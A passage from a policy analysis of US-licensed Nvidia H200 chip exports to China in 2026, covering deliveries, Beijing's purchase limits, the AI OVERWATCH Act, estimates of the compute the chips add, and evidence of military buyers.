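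Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper products to China then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. That was about 2.2 percent of its data-centre revenue, up from less than 1 percent in the previous quarter. The Hopper generation includes the H200 and the H20, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* noted that Nvidia did not say how much of the revenue came from the H200. If all of it did, and each chip cost about $30,000, the total would be 80,000 chips. The $30,000 price is an assumption, but the actual price would have to be far below that for the total to approach the 879,868 chips approved.

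Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s by early November, a source told Reuters, which is consistent with an estimate of total deliveries in the tens of thousands. The same Reuters report, published by CNA as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, cited two people familiar with the matter who said that about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting entry to the mainland.

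The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times what Nvidia reported for the quarter. Either Nvidia had not booked most of the chips as sales, or the sources' number is too high. If the number is right, most of the chips that BIS approved may have left the United States without reaching their users. BIS has treated Hong Kong as part of China for export licensing since 2020, so a chip in a Hong Kong warehouse already counts as exported under American rules, and Nvidia should have paid the 25 percent duty on it.

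On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason, according to Mathur (2026) in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*. Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast, but it had done the same in August and then made $2.4 billion of such sales, so Kress's statement is better evidence of a halt. Nvidia has not said whether the halt is permanent.

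Nvidia halted shipments five days after Huang resigned over an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for chip smuggling. American officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang returned 11 days after resigning, after Trump lobbied the board. The company may have stopped shipping to reassure regulators, as one market strategist suggested to Agence France-Presse (also in CBS News, *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*). It also had few sales left to lose. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that China had largely refused delivery before the halt, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

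### Beijing's limits on buyers

Chinese officials began discussing restrictions within days of Trump's announcement. The National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many H200s they wanted and for what purpose. One proposal would have required companies to buy domestic chips in a set ratio to H200s.

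By July officials were telling companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, according to the technology publication The Information. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, less than a quarter of the number BIS had licensed by May. They wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference.

This division makes sense for Beijing. The H200's processing speed and Nvidia's software matter most in training, where Chinese chips are weakest, while inference gives domestic chipmakers a large and steady market. China could thus use the H200 for training without giving up its plan to replace it. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). American licensing did not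 noticeably slow that growth, but too few H200s arrived to have much effect.

Chinese companies still wanted American chips. By late October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Some H200s were arriving through intermediaries. Reuters also reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product allowed under American rules, worth over $35 billion at list prices. Beijing could block these orders too, but they suggest that the companies lacked approved H200s rather than interest in Nvidia's products.

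China's limits explain only part of the delay. Nvidia said the American review took more than half a year and led to strict conditions and limited volumes. Both governments were holding up sales in the first months of 2026. Once BIS had licensed 879,868 chips, China's limits were tighter than the American ones.

### Chinese comments on the licence conditions

The American conditions took time partly because Nvidia and its customers had views on them. In January 2026, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told more than a dozen officials writing the export terms that he had met Trump and Huang, and that "He wants this to go fast," according to Freedom Bunker.

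Teter told members of Congress on 2 December 2026, in the same closed session where he discussed the H20 payment, that the Commerce Department had shared its proposed conditions with Nvidia early that year. Nvidia then asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu for their views, and the companies sent back edits. At Kessler's request, Teter joined a call with American agencies to explain the companies' position. This account comes from the House committee's summary of the testimony, which Reuters reported in *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (Khaleej Times, 2026). It is unclear whether the department adopted any of the edits.

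A Commerce Department spokesperson replied that agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with individual licence applicants, and that the process had produced "a lengthy and robust set of licence conditions" that protected national security. This only partly answers the criticism that the companies the conditions were meant to restrain, including Nvidia, the applicant, had a chance to rewrite them.

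There was a practical reason to ask, because the buyers had to disclose their remote users and security measures, and there would be no sales if they rejected the terms. Officials negotiating an ordinary commercial contract would want to know whether the buyers would accept. But the government had presented these conditions as the safeguard that made the concession acceptable, so it matters a good deal whether the edits clarified or weakened them, and publishing the drafts would settle that question.

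### Congress and the AI OVERWATCH Act

The GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies priority in buying advanced chips, passed the Senate in 2025. But Nvidia, with White House backing, led a successful lobbying effort to keep it out of that year's defence bill. Republican Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the act, maintains that its core principles were included in the H200 rule.

Eleven days after Trump's announcement, Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in the House, modelled on the procedure Congress has used for foreign arms sales since 1976. The administration would have to notify Congress before approving exports of advanced AI chips to China and five other countries, and Congress would have 30 days to block a sale by joint resolution, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance*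 (2025). The president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would need two-thirds majorities to stop a sale he was determined to make. The 30-day notice might have mattered more, because it would have made licences public months before the November release did.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill. He endorsed a social media post arguing that it would handicap Trump's ability to position the United States against China. Mast answered that Sacks was free to advise the president to sell H200s, and that he himself advised against it. Mast's committee approved the bill in January by 42 votes to 2, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, supported it but would have preferred a direct ban on H200 sales. Darrell Issa, a Republican who voted present, worried that Congress would become a regulator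 and that its reviews would hold up production.

The Senate put its own version into the annual defence bill in July. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) lists its main provisions:

- It bars exports of the most advanced AI chips to countries of concern for 18 months.
- For less advanced chips such as the H200, the Commerce Department must certify to Congress that exports will not reduce American supply, break the rules on users or let unauthorised parties in remotely.
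- Every export needs its own licence, so no administration could issue a blanket approval.

The list omits the 30-day review and the power to block a sale. This version would leave H200 sales legal and write much of the January rule into law. It would have a larger effect on trade negotiations. BIS issued the H200 rule within weeks of a presidential post, but under this version a president would need a new law to offer Xi Blackwell chips during the 18 months or to drop the H200 conditions. Sacks was right that this kind of bill limits the president's discretion, and many of its supporters want that. Trump has repeatedly said that he opposes selling Blackwell chips to China, so the ban would constrain him only if he changed his mind.

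The White House later worked on the text without endorsing it. It added provisions against Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

A former congressman argued in Townhall that the bill would repeat a mistake from 1998, when Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by marketing satellites without American parts. The comparison is reasonable for customers in third countries, who can choose a Chinese supplier if American terms become too burdensome. It is weaker for China, where the government already steers companies towards domestic chips whether or not Washington permits sales.

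Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, removed the bill's last obstacle in the negotiations on 3 December 2026 by agreeing to include it in the final defence package. House and Senate leaders had already approved it, along with separate bills on chipmaking equipment and chip tracking. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the text changed little. Both chambers still have to pass the package, as they have every year for half a century, and Trump has yet to sign it.

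## Estimating what H200 sales add to China's computing power

Most published estimates of how much computing power H200 sales would add in China date from December 2025 to March 2026, before the chips had arrived in quantity. They assumed that Nvidia would sell as many as American rules allowed or as many as China wanted. By November 2026 Nvidia had delivered perhaps a tenth of the chips BIS had licensed, but the method behind the estimates works just as well with smaller numbers.

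It compares how much compute each country gains in a year, with and without the sale:

lead = (U − D) ÷ (C + N − S)

U is the compute the United States would gain without the sale, and C is the compute China would gain without it. N is the computing power of the H200s that reach China. S is the compute China loses because the imports replace chips it would otherwise have made or bought. D is the compute American customers lose because factories make H200s instead of newer chips for them. Without a sale, the American lead is U ÷ C. Because C is much smaller than U, an error of 100,000 chips in C changes this ratio far more than the same error in U.

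### How many chips the rule allows

The January rule caps exports at half of what the maker has shipped to American customers. Nvidia does not publish that number. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) put total H200 sales at two million and assumed that 85 percent went to American buyers, which gives a cap of 850,000. Including AMD's MI325X brings the total to the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the cap at about 890,000 chips, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) gives a range of 787,000 to one million.

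These figures are close to the 879,868 chips that BIS had approved by 11 May. That may be a coincidence, or BIS may have approved applications until it reached the cap. This would explain why it approved only 26 percent of the chips that companies sought.

Some forecasts assumed much larger sales. CNAS calculated that exports could reach the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s if BIS licensed every chip the rule newly allowed. Before the rule existed, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought Nvidia might export three million H200s in 2026. CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China* explains that this would roughly match China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the export controls.

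### Converting H200s into B300-equivalents

IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) forecast that American companies would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026, or 26.1 million H100-equivalents, mostly in Taiwanese factories. One B300 therefore counts as about 3.8 H100s. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, so 890,000 H200s come to about 230,000 B300-equivalents.

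This conversion uses TPP, the measure in the American rules, which counts the B300's speed on 4-bit numbers. IFP found in December 2025 that AI companies were not yet using that extra speed to train models. Other measures give very different values for the same shipment.

| Measure | H200 | B300 | One H200 in B300s | 890,000 H200s in B300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed if 4-bit arithmetic works for everything | 1,979 trillion operations per second (8-bit) | 15,000 trillion (4-bit) | 0.13 | about 120,000 |
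| TPP | 15,800 | 60,000 | 0.26 | about 230,000 |
| Speed in 8-bit arithmetic | 1,979 trillion | 5,000 trillion | 0.40 | about 350,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.8 terabytes per second | 8 terabytes per second | 0.60 | about 530,000 |

A company that trains models in 8-bit arithmetic would count the shipment as 350,000 B300s, and a company that mainly runs models for users might count it as 530,000. The worked example below uses TPP because the production forecasts are in TPP, but TPP probably understates what the chips were worth to Chinese buyers in 2026.

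A comparison can also be distorted when the two chips' figures are based on different assumptions. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) credits the H200 with 13 times the computing performance of the H20, because it compares 3,958 trillion operations per second with the H20's 296 trillion. Nvidia's higher figure for the H200, used here, is based on the assumption that the chip can skip half of the calculations because they involve zeros, while the H20 figure is not. Without that assumption, the H200 is 6.7 times as fast.

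Specifications also overstate the performance of Huawei's Ascend 910C, which on paper counts as about three quarters of an H100. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that it performed only 60 percent as well as an H100, according to CFR. A B300-equivalent made up of Huawei chips therefore provides less computing power in practice than one made up of imported H200s.

### China's output without the sale

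IFP's October 2025 report used two forecasts of Huawei's 2026 output, 62,000 B300-equivalents from the research firm SemiAnalysis and 160,000 from Bloomberg. IFP averaged the two and added 50% to account for other Chinese chipmakers, which gave 167,000 for the whole country. The forecasts come mostly from models of factory capacity, not from counts of finished chips.

Huawei's reported shipments of 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026 suggest that IFP's range was too low. IFP counts a 910C as about a fifth of a B300 and the older 910B as about a tenth, so the shipments came to between 57,000 and 114,000 B300-equivalents, depending on the mix of models. At that pace, the full-year total would be 114,000 to 229,000. Some of the chips may contain parts that Huawei stockpiled earlier, but they still add to the compute that Chinese companies can use.

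The baseline should also include smuggled chips. Some buyers would stop smuggling once they could import legally, so part of a licensed sale replaces chips that would have arrived anyway. Feith (2026), in Senate committee testimony titled *AI and the American Dream*, cited an estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025. IFP calculated that the American lead in 2026 would fall from 31 times to less than 12 times if China smuggled in 4 percent of American output.

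### The calculation with the cap and with actual deliveries

The simplest comparison is between all American output and Huawei's. Without H200 sales, American output of 6.89 million B300-equivalents is 43 times Huawei's if Huawei makes 160,000, and 111 times if it makes 62,000. Selling China the full cap of 230,000 B300-equivalents would raise the Chinese total to between 292,000 and 390,000 and cut the American lead to between 18 and 24 times.

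Nvidia's accounts suggest that it delivered about 80,000 H200s by late October, or about 89,000 if buyers paid the $27,000 per chip that IFP reports. The table below uses the lower figure and also includes Beijing's reported limit of 200,000 chips and a case in which the 600,000 chips reportedly stored in Hong Kong reach their buyers. The last column uses IFP's broader comparison of the 75 percent of American output that stays in the United States with the output of all Chinese chipmakers.

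| H200s reaching Chinese users | B300-equivalents | Lead, all American output against Huawei plus imports | Lead, IFP's broader comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 43–111 | 31 |
| 80,000 (estimated deliveries) | 21,000 | 38–83 | 27 |
| 200,000 (Beijing's reported limit) | 53,000 | 32–60 | 24 |
| 680,000 (deliveries plus the Hong Kong stock) | 180,000 | 20–29 | 15 |
| 890,000 (estimated cap) | 230,000 | 18–24 | 13 |

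The chips delivered by late October reduced the lead only slightly in either comparison. But China could admit the Hong Kong stock within weeks without any new American licence, and that would reduce the lead nearly as much as if Nvidia had delivered the full cap.

The effect of H200 sales looks smaller if Huawei's own output is higher. If Huawei ships 229,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, the American lead over Huawei starts at 30 times, and H200 sales up to the full cap reduce that lead to 15 times.

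The same sensitivity explains the percentages in the published studies. IAPS found that the full cap would raise China's processing power by over 250 percent relative to its projected 2026 baseline. If 230,000 B300-equivalents produce that increase, the baseline is about 90,000. IFP wrote that one million H200s would give Chinese AI labs about four times the computing power of the chips China could make in the year. That implies Chinese output of about 66,000 B300-equivalents, near the bottom of the forecast range. Measured against IFP's national figure of 167,000, the 890,000 chips would add about 140 percent.

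McGuire estimated more cautiously that three million H200s would "at least triple" the computing power China could add in a year. On IFP's baseline, they would multiply it by nearly six.

### Why the published leads differ

Estimates of the American lead without any H200 sales range from 21 to 111 times. They cover different companies and use different units, but mostly rely on the same production forecasts.

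| Estimate for 2026, with no H200 sales | American side | Chinese side | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP's production forecasts, divided directly | All American chip designers | Huawei | 43–111 |
| IFP, October 2025 | Three quarters of that output | All Chinese chipmakers | 31 |
| IFP, December 2025, 8-bit arithmetic | Three quarters of that output | All Chinese chipmakers | 21 |
| IFP, December 2025, 4-bit arithmetic | Three quarters of that output | All Chinese chipmakers | 49 |
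| CFR, December 2025 | Nvidia | Huawei, on aggressive assumptions | about 25 |

IFP got its December figures by changing the unit in its October ones. It counted a B300 at its full TPP of 60,000 in October but only at its 8-bit speed, worth 40,000, in December, so every Chinese chip became worth 1.5 times as many B300s. China's 167,000 B300 equivalents became 250,000, and America's 5.17 million is about 21 times that. For the 4-bit case, IFP tripled the speed of about 70 percent of American chips, which raises the ratio to about 49.

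IFP's December report gives conflicting ranges for the US lead in computing power if H200 sales to China were unlimited. The summary gives 6.7 to 1.2 times. The main text gives two ranges, 4.0 to 1.3 times and 6.7 to 2.1 times, and describes both as cases in which American companies use 4-bit arithmetic. The first must be the 8-bit case because it starts from the lower lead, so its 4-bit label is probably a mistake. The difference between 1.2 and 1.3 is unexplained but too small to matter.

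These ranges are based on far more chips than the rule allows. In the mildest scenario, China spends the price of 26 percent of Nvidia's planned output on H200s, which provide 70 percent as much compute per dollar as Blackwell chips. With IFP's inputs, that comes to about two million H200s, more than twice the cap. The other scenarios assume even larger purchases. The estimates of a lead of 4 times or less therefore apply to a policy that the administration considered in December but did not adopt.

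All these ratios also compare a single year's production, but chips from earlier years keep working. IFP cited an estimate that the United States had only five times China's AI supercomputing capacity in late 2025. The gap in existing capacity is smaller than the gap in annual production because China bought many Nvidia chips before the controls tightened and smuggled others afterwards.

### Chips that the sale displaces

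H200 sales could take orders from Huawei and factory capacity from American customers, but the numbers above limit both effects.

Huawei could probably sell nearly everything it made, so H200 imports would have displaced few of its chips. Even if imports at the full cap had displaced Huawei's entire output, China would still have come out ahead on the forecasts IFP used, gaining 230,000 B300-equivalents and losing at most 160,000. At Huawei's higher production pace in the first half of 2026, the gain and loss would roughly cancel out.

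The effect on Huawei's future chips is harder to measure. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese suppliers gained customers while Nvidia could not ship, and that real competition was emerging in inference. A total American ban could also push China's best developers towards Huawei, whose software would improve as they used it. IFP answered that Beijing was already pushing developers there. It had made DeepSeek work with Huawei's chips, and as a result DeepSeek failed to complete a training run, although it owned Nvidia chips. IFP also argued that better software would be of little use if Huawei could not make enough chips to run it.

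Whether selling H200s to China would leave fewer for American buyers depends on whether the chips come from stock or from new production. IFP found only weak public evidence that selling existing stock would do so. Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s in late 2025, and sales of the H100 and H200 had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. But cloud customers still wanted to use these chips, and the typical price of renting an H200 rose from $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025. Some American companies might therefore have bought the stock at the price offered to China.

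Making new H200s, by contrast, can delay production of Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, because both use the same type of memory stack. An H200 needs six stacks and a B200 eight, so when memory is the bottleneck, 100,000 H200s delay about 75,000 B200s. IFP calculated that American customers would lose 1.7 times as much processing power as Chinese buyers gained. By early March Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s for China. It then moved factory capacity to its next generation of chips for American customers while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. Later that month, its chief executive said H200 production would restart.

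The loss is large in absolute terms but has little effect on the American lead. If all 890,000 H200s had come from new production, they would have delayed about 670,000 B200s, equivalent to 445,000 B300s or 6 percent of American output. That would have cut the lead from 18–24 times to 17–22 times. The real effect would have been smaller because Nvidia already had H200s in stock, and some of the delayed chips would have reached American buyers a few months later.

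### What the chips can do in training and inference

A country with slower chips can match a cluster of faster ones by buying more chips, so the practical disadvantage is the extra cost. IFP estimated that a Chinese company would pay about 50 percent more for a training cluster built from H200s than an American company would pay for an equally powerful one built from B300s.

Servers make up 71 percent of the cost of a B300 cluster, networking 19 percent and energy 10 percent. Matching the cluster's 8-bit speed takes 2.25 times as many H200 servers. Each H200 server rents for about 55 percent of the price of a B300 server, so the servers cost 1.23 times as much in total. Networking costs rise with the number of servers, to 2.25 times, and energy costs rise to about 1.5 times. Weighted by their shares, these increases make the H200 cluster cost about 1.45 times as much as the B300 cluster (0.71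 × 1.23 + 0.19 × 2.25 + 0.10 × 1.5).

The result depends on the number format and on prices. If developers learn to train models entirely in 4-bit arithmetic, a Chinese company would need 6.75 H200 servers to match each American B300 server, and its cluster would cost four to five times as much as the American one. IFP also used American rental prices as a proxy for purchase prices. At the tripled prices that sellers in China were asking in October 2026, an H200 cluster would cost more than three times as much as its American counterpart if B300 prices stayed the same. Those prices reflected scarcity, so they are a poor guide to what the chips would have cost if sales were unrestricted.

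For inference, Nvidia advertised its Blackwell systems as up to 30 times as fast as the H200. IFP divided this figure by 2 because the claim relied on 4-bit calculations, which few companies were using at scale, by 3.5 because China might link H200s into larger groups than Nvidia's test allowed, and by 2.5 because H200s are cheaper. That left Blackwell with an advantage of about 1.7 times per dollar. The division by 3.5 is the least certain, since Nvidia no longer seems to sell the product that linked Hopper chips such as the H200 in this way. Industry experts told IFP that without that product, running a large model at normal commercial speed on H200s would cost 2.5 to 5 times as much.

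IAPS made the largest claim about inference, calculating that DeepSeek could in theory serve over 800 million users a month with 100,000 H200s, about as many users as OpenAI reported. At that rate, the roughly 80,000 chips delivered by October could serve about 640 million. But a chip can only serve 8,000 users a month if they ask short questions, spread evenly through the day. AI agents that work on a task for hours need far more compute per user. Beijing also wanted companies to use the H200s for training, so the chips probably did little to expand Chinese AI services.

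### From computing power to model capability

More compute does not translate directly into better models. In December 2026, the chief science officer of the American AI company Anthropic wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable models of their time, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

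A fairly small number of H200s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a cluster achieves a third of its peak speed, 10,000 H200s need almost a year for the run, and 80,000 need about six weeks. Several large Chinese companies had each received about 10,000 by November, so none could complete such a run quickly with its new H200s alone. But each could combine them with older Nvidia chips, and training in 8-bit arithmetic could halve the time.

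backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for efforts to slow the spread of AI by monitoring compute. A reply noted that Kaplan's figure covers most Claude models but not all, so the strongest ones may have used more. The figure also comes from a company with its own unpublished algorithms. A Chinese company without them would need more operations to reach the same result.

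Kaplan's comparison of older models shows how much capability can change without a larger training run. He used pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the post, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index that combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, which normally indicates a larger or better pretraining run, but it scored 137 against o3's 149.

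Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and developers strengthen the approaches that score well. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, and generating the attempts is inference, which the H200 does relatively well. So these results weaken the link between a model's capability and the size of its pretraining run more than the link between its capability and total compute.

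Algorithmic progress itself depends on compute, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. IFP noted in October 2025 that leading companies probably use most of their development compute for research rather than for training the models they release. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, applied a simple model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

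software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Tadepalli was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which attributed 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI tools. After allowing for the extra chips Anthropic would have bought to go with those tools, Tadepalli put AI's share at less than half. METR's figure is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

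Greenblatt's formula can roughly estimate how many months of progress the H200s are worth to China, but it requires a figure for China's existing compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates this from the demand for Chinese AI services and the compute needed for training. It estimates that Chinese companies must have at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, and would have 2.8 million if their chips were busy only 20 percent of the time.

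The full cap of 890,000 H200s would add between 32 and 160 percent to China's stock of computing power. If research compute grew in proportion and the number of researchers stayed the same, software progress would speed up by between 13 and 54 percent. Over a year, that would add about one and a half to six and a half months of extra progress. The 80,000 chips delivered would add 3 to 14 percent to the stock, and between five days and a little over three weeks of extra progress.

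These figures are only illustrations. The formula describes a single company, and the calculation assumes that the chips run for a full year and that Chinese companies divide them between research and other work in the same proportions as their existing chips. It ignores the better models that larger training runs would produce, and the Chinese practice of training models on the outputs of American models, which reduces the need for research compute. Still, the gap between weeks and months would remain even with large errors in the assumptions.

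Some algorithms work well only at large scale, so extra compute may be more valuable than the formula implies. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient but runs of 10^25 operations 4 times as efficient. A company with few chips would gain little from copying such a technique. But 10,000 H200s could complete a run of 10^25 operations in about five weeks, so the large Chinese companies can probably train at that scale already.

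A sale of a fixed size also matters less the later it happens. On IFP's estimates, the installed stock of Nvidia chips worldwide grew from 1.02 million B300-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 3.34 million a year later, and would reach 7.68 million by the end of 2026. The full cap equals 23 percent of the 2024 stock, 7 percent of the 2025 stock and 3 percent of the 2026 stock. The delays in Washington and Beijing therefore reduced the value of the licensed chips even if China eventually admits them all. The chips lose value more slowly relative to China's own stock. The research group Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay behind Nvidia for the rest of the decade even if it meets its targets, so imports could continue to provide a substantial part of Chinese companies' computing power.

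Estimates of months gained are useful for policy only if officials know how large a lead they need. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, GovAI researcher Zilan Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States should be. Nobody had a clear answer, although evaluations over the past year had consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones.

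## Military use of chips sold to commercial buyers

The January rule barred military users, but all four buyers named in the published licence records (Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD) are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Together they had approval for 272,000 chips, 31 percent of the total. According to Outlook India, McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had done a serious security review.

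### What the Pentagon's list means

Congress created the list of Chinese military companies in Section 1260H of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021. It covers companies operating in the United States that belong to, act for or are affiliated with certain Chinese military, security or government bodies. It also covers companies that contribute to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian companies and research to strengthen its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

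The main legal effect of listing is to restrict the Pentagon's own purchasing. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been unable to sign contracts with listed companies, and from June 2027 it cannot buy goods that contain their products. *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (Kobes, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) explains that a listed company does not automatically count as a "military end user" under export rules, which define that term differently. The listing is a red flag that requires an exporter to investigate before shipping. BIS can therefore license H200s to Tencent without breaking its ban on military users, provided it judges that Tencent is not a military end user.

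The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives the grounds for each company's designation in a sentence or two. SASAC, the government body that supervises state-owned companies, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) appear repeatedly in these explanations.

| Company | Chips approved by May 2026 | Listed since | Pentagon's stated grounds |
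|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | January 2025 | Indirect affiliation with the PLA |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | June 2026 | Indirect affiliation with SASAC; affiliation with MIIT |
| Baidu | 43,000 | June 2026 | Indirect affiliation with SASAC; affiliation with MIIT |
| BYD | 4,000 | June 2026 | Affiliation with SASAC and MIIT; links to a military-civil fusion zone |

Only Tencent's entry mentions the PLA. The other three are based on ties to civilian bodies that a large Chinese technology company could hardly avoid dealing with.

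All four companies reject the Pentagon's "Chinese military company" label. Tencent said it would challenge its listing, according to Ynetnews' *Pentagon targets Alibaba, Baidu and BYD over alleged China military ties*, but neither Tencent nor Baidu had done so by early October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba, Baidu, and BYD Flagged as 'Chinese Military Company' by Pentagon* reported that Baidu called the suggestion "entirely baseless" and that BYD promised to use every administrative and legal means to clear its name.

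Alibaba sued the Pentagon for classifying it as a Chinese military affiliate, which forced the Pentagon to produce its evidence. Most of it is news reports, according to Global Voices' *Alibaba sues Pentagon to denounce being classified as a Chinese military affiliate* (2026). The Pentagon pointed to a satellite-positioning venture that Alibaba founded with the state arms maker Norinco, and to Alibaba's seat on an AI standards committee under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Alibaba gave up its 50 percent share of the venture in 2018, though its executives allegedly still control a large stake. Alibaba says that it serves shops and consumers, and that obeying Chinese law does not make it a military company. The evidence shows partnerships and state influence, but does not show that the PLA uses Alibaba's computers.

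In October a judge barred the government from denying Pentagon contracts to companies that share lobbyists with Alibaba, but left Alibaba on the China blacklist, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*.

The dates also weaken the 31 percent figure as a criticism of BIS. BIS had approved all the chips by 11 May, four weeks before the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to its list. Only Tencent, with 17 percent of the chips, was on the list at the time. But Prothom Alo's *US says BYD, Baidu, Alibaba and other tech giants are aiding China's* reports that the Pentagon had briefly posted a version in February that named the other three, so Commerce officials had reason to expect the additions.

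### How researchers read military tenders

The PLA's purchase notices are better evidence of military use. The PLA publishes many of them, partly to attract companies outside the traditional defence industry. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, used keyword searches and a language model to find more than 9,000 AI-related notices from 2023 and 2024. The model translated the notices, and the researchers then read a large subset, checking the Chinese originals. Most budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away, which suggests experiments more than large-scale deployment.

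The totals depend heavily on the search. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) searched 850,000 records since 2020 for Chinese words meaning "smart" and "intelligence", and found only 1,617 matches. Neither total includes classified purchases or is a good measure of how much AI the PLA uses.

WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) is the largest count for chips. It covers more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 of them name a specific AI chip. Nvidia's A100 appears in 177, the A800 (a version of the A100 for China) in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. BIS did not restrict the A100 until October 2022, so some of those requests were for chips that Chinese buyers could still import freely.

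Despite the title of WireScreen's report, its records do not show whether controlled chips ultimately reached the military, as The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* points out. Reuters, in a review of papers, patents and tenders carried by BusinessWorld, could not determine whether the PLA had stockpiled its Nvidia chips before the controls began.

According to these records, the PLA can benefit from American chips by buying them, renting time on chips that someone else owns, or using a model that a commercial company trained on them. Licence conditions affect each route differently.

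### Buying chips

In October 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an bought two Nvidia H200 chips for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000). The university researches military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and has been on the Entity List since 2001, so BIS would normally have refused a licence. *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, reports that the chips were for the university's management school and came from a little-known local supplier.

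The purchase shows that a blacklisted buyer can get an H200, but not that the chip was originally sold under a license. The price was more than twice the roughly $27,000 that Nvidia reportedly charged per chip, so the supplier could have resold either a licensed H200 or a smuggled one at a profit.

Other purchases were also small. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. C4ADS believes the true number is much higher, since it counted only chips named in documents from those six months.

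McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a May 2025 tender in which a PLA laboratory sought sixteen H100s to model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors, with help from DeepSeek and Alibaba language models. WireScreen found a cyber unit that wanted servers able to run hashcat, a password-cracking program. The largest contract it documented, worth about $55 million, was for a 474-server cluster at the National University of Defense Technology.

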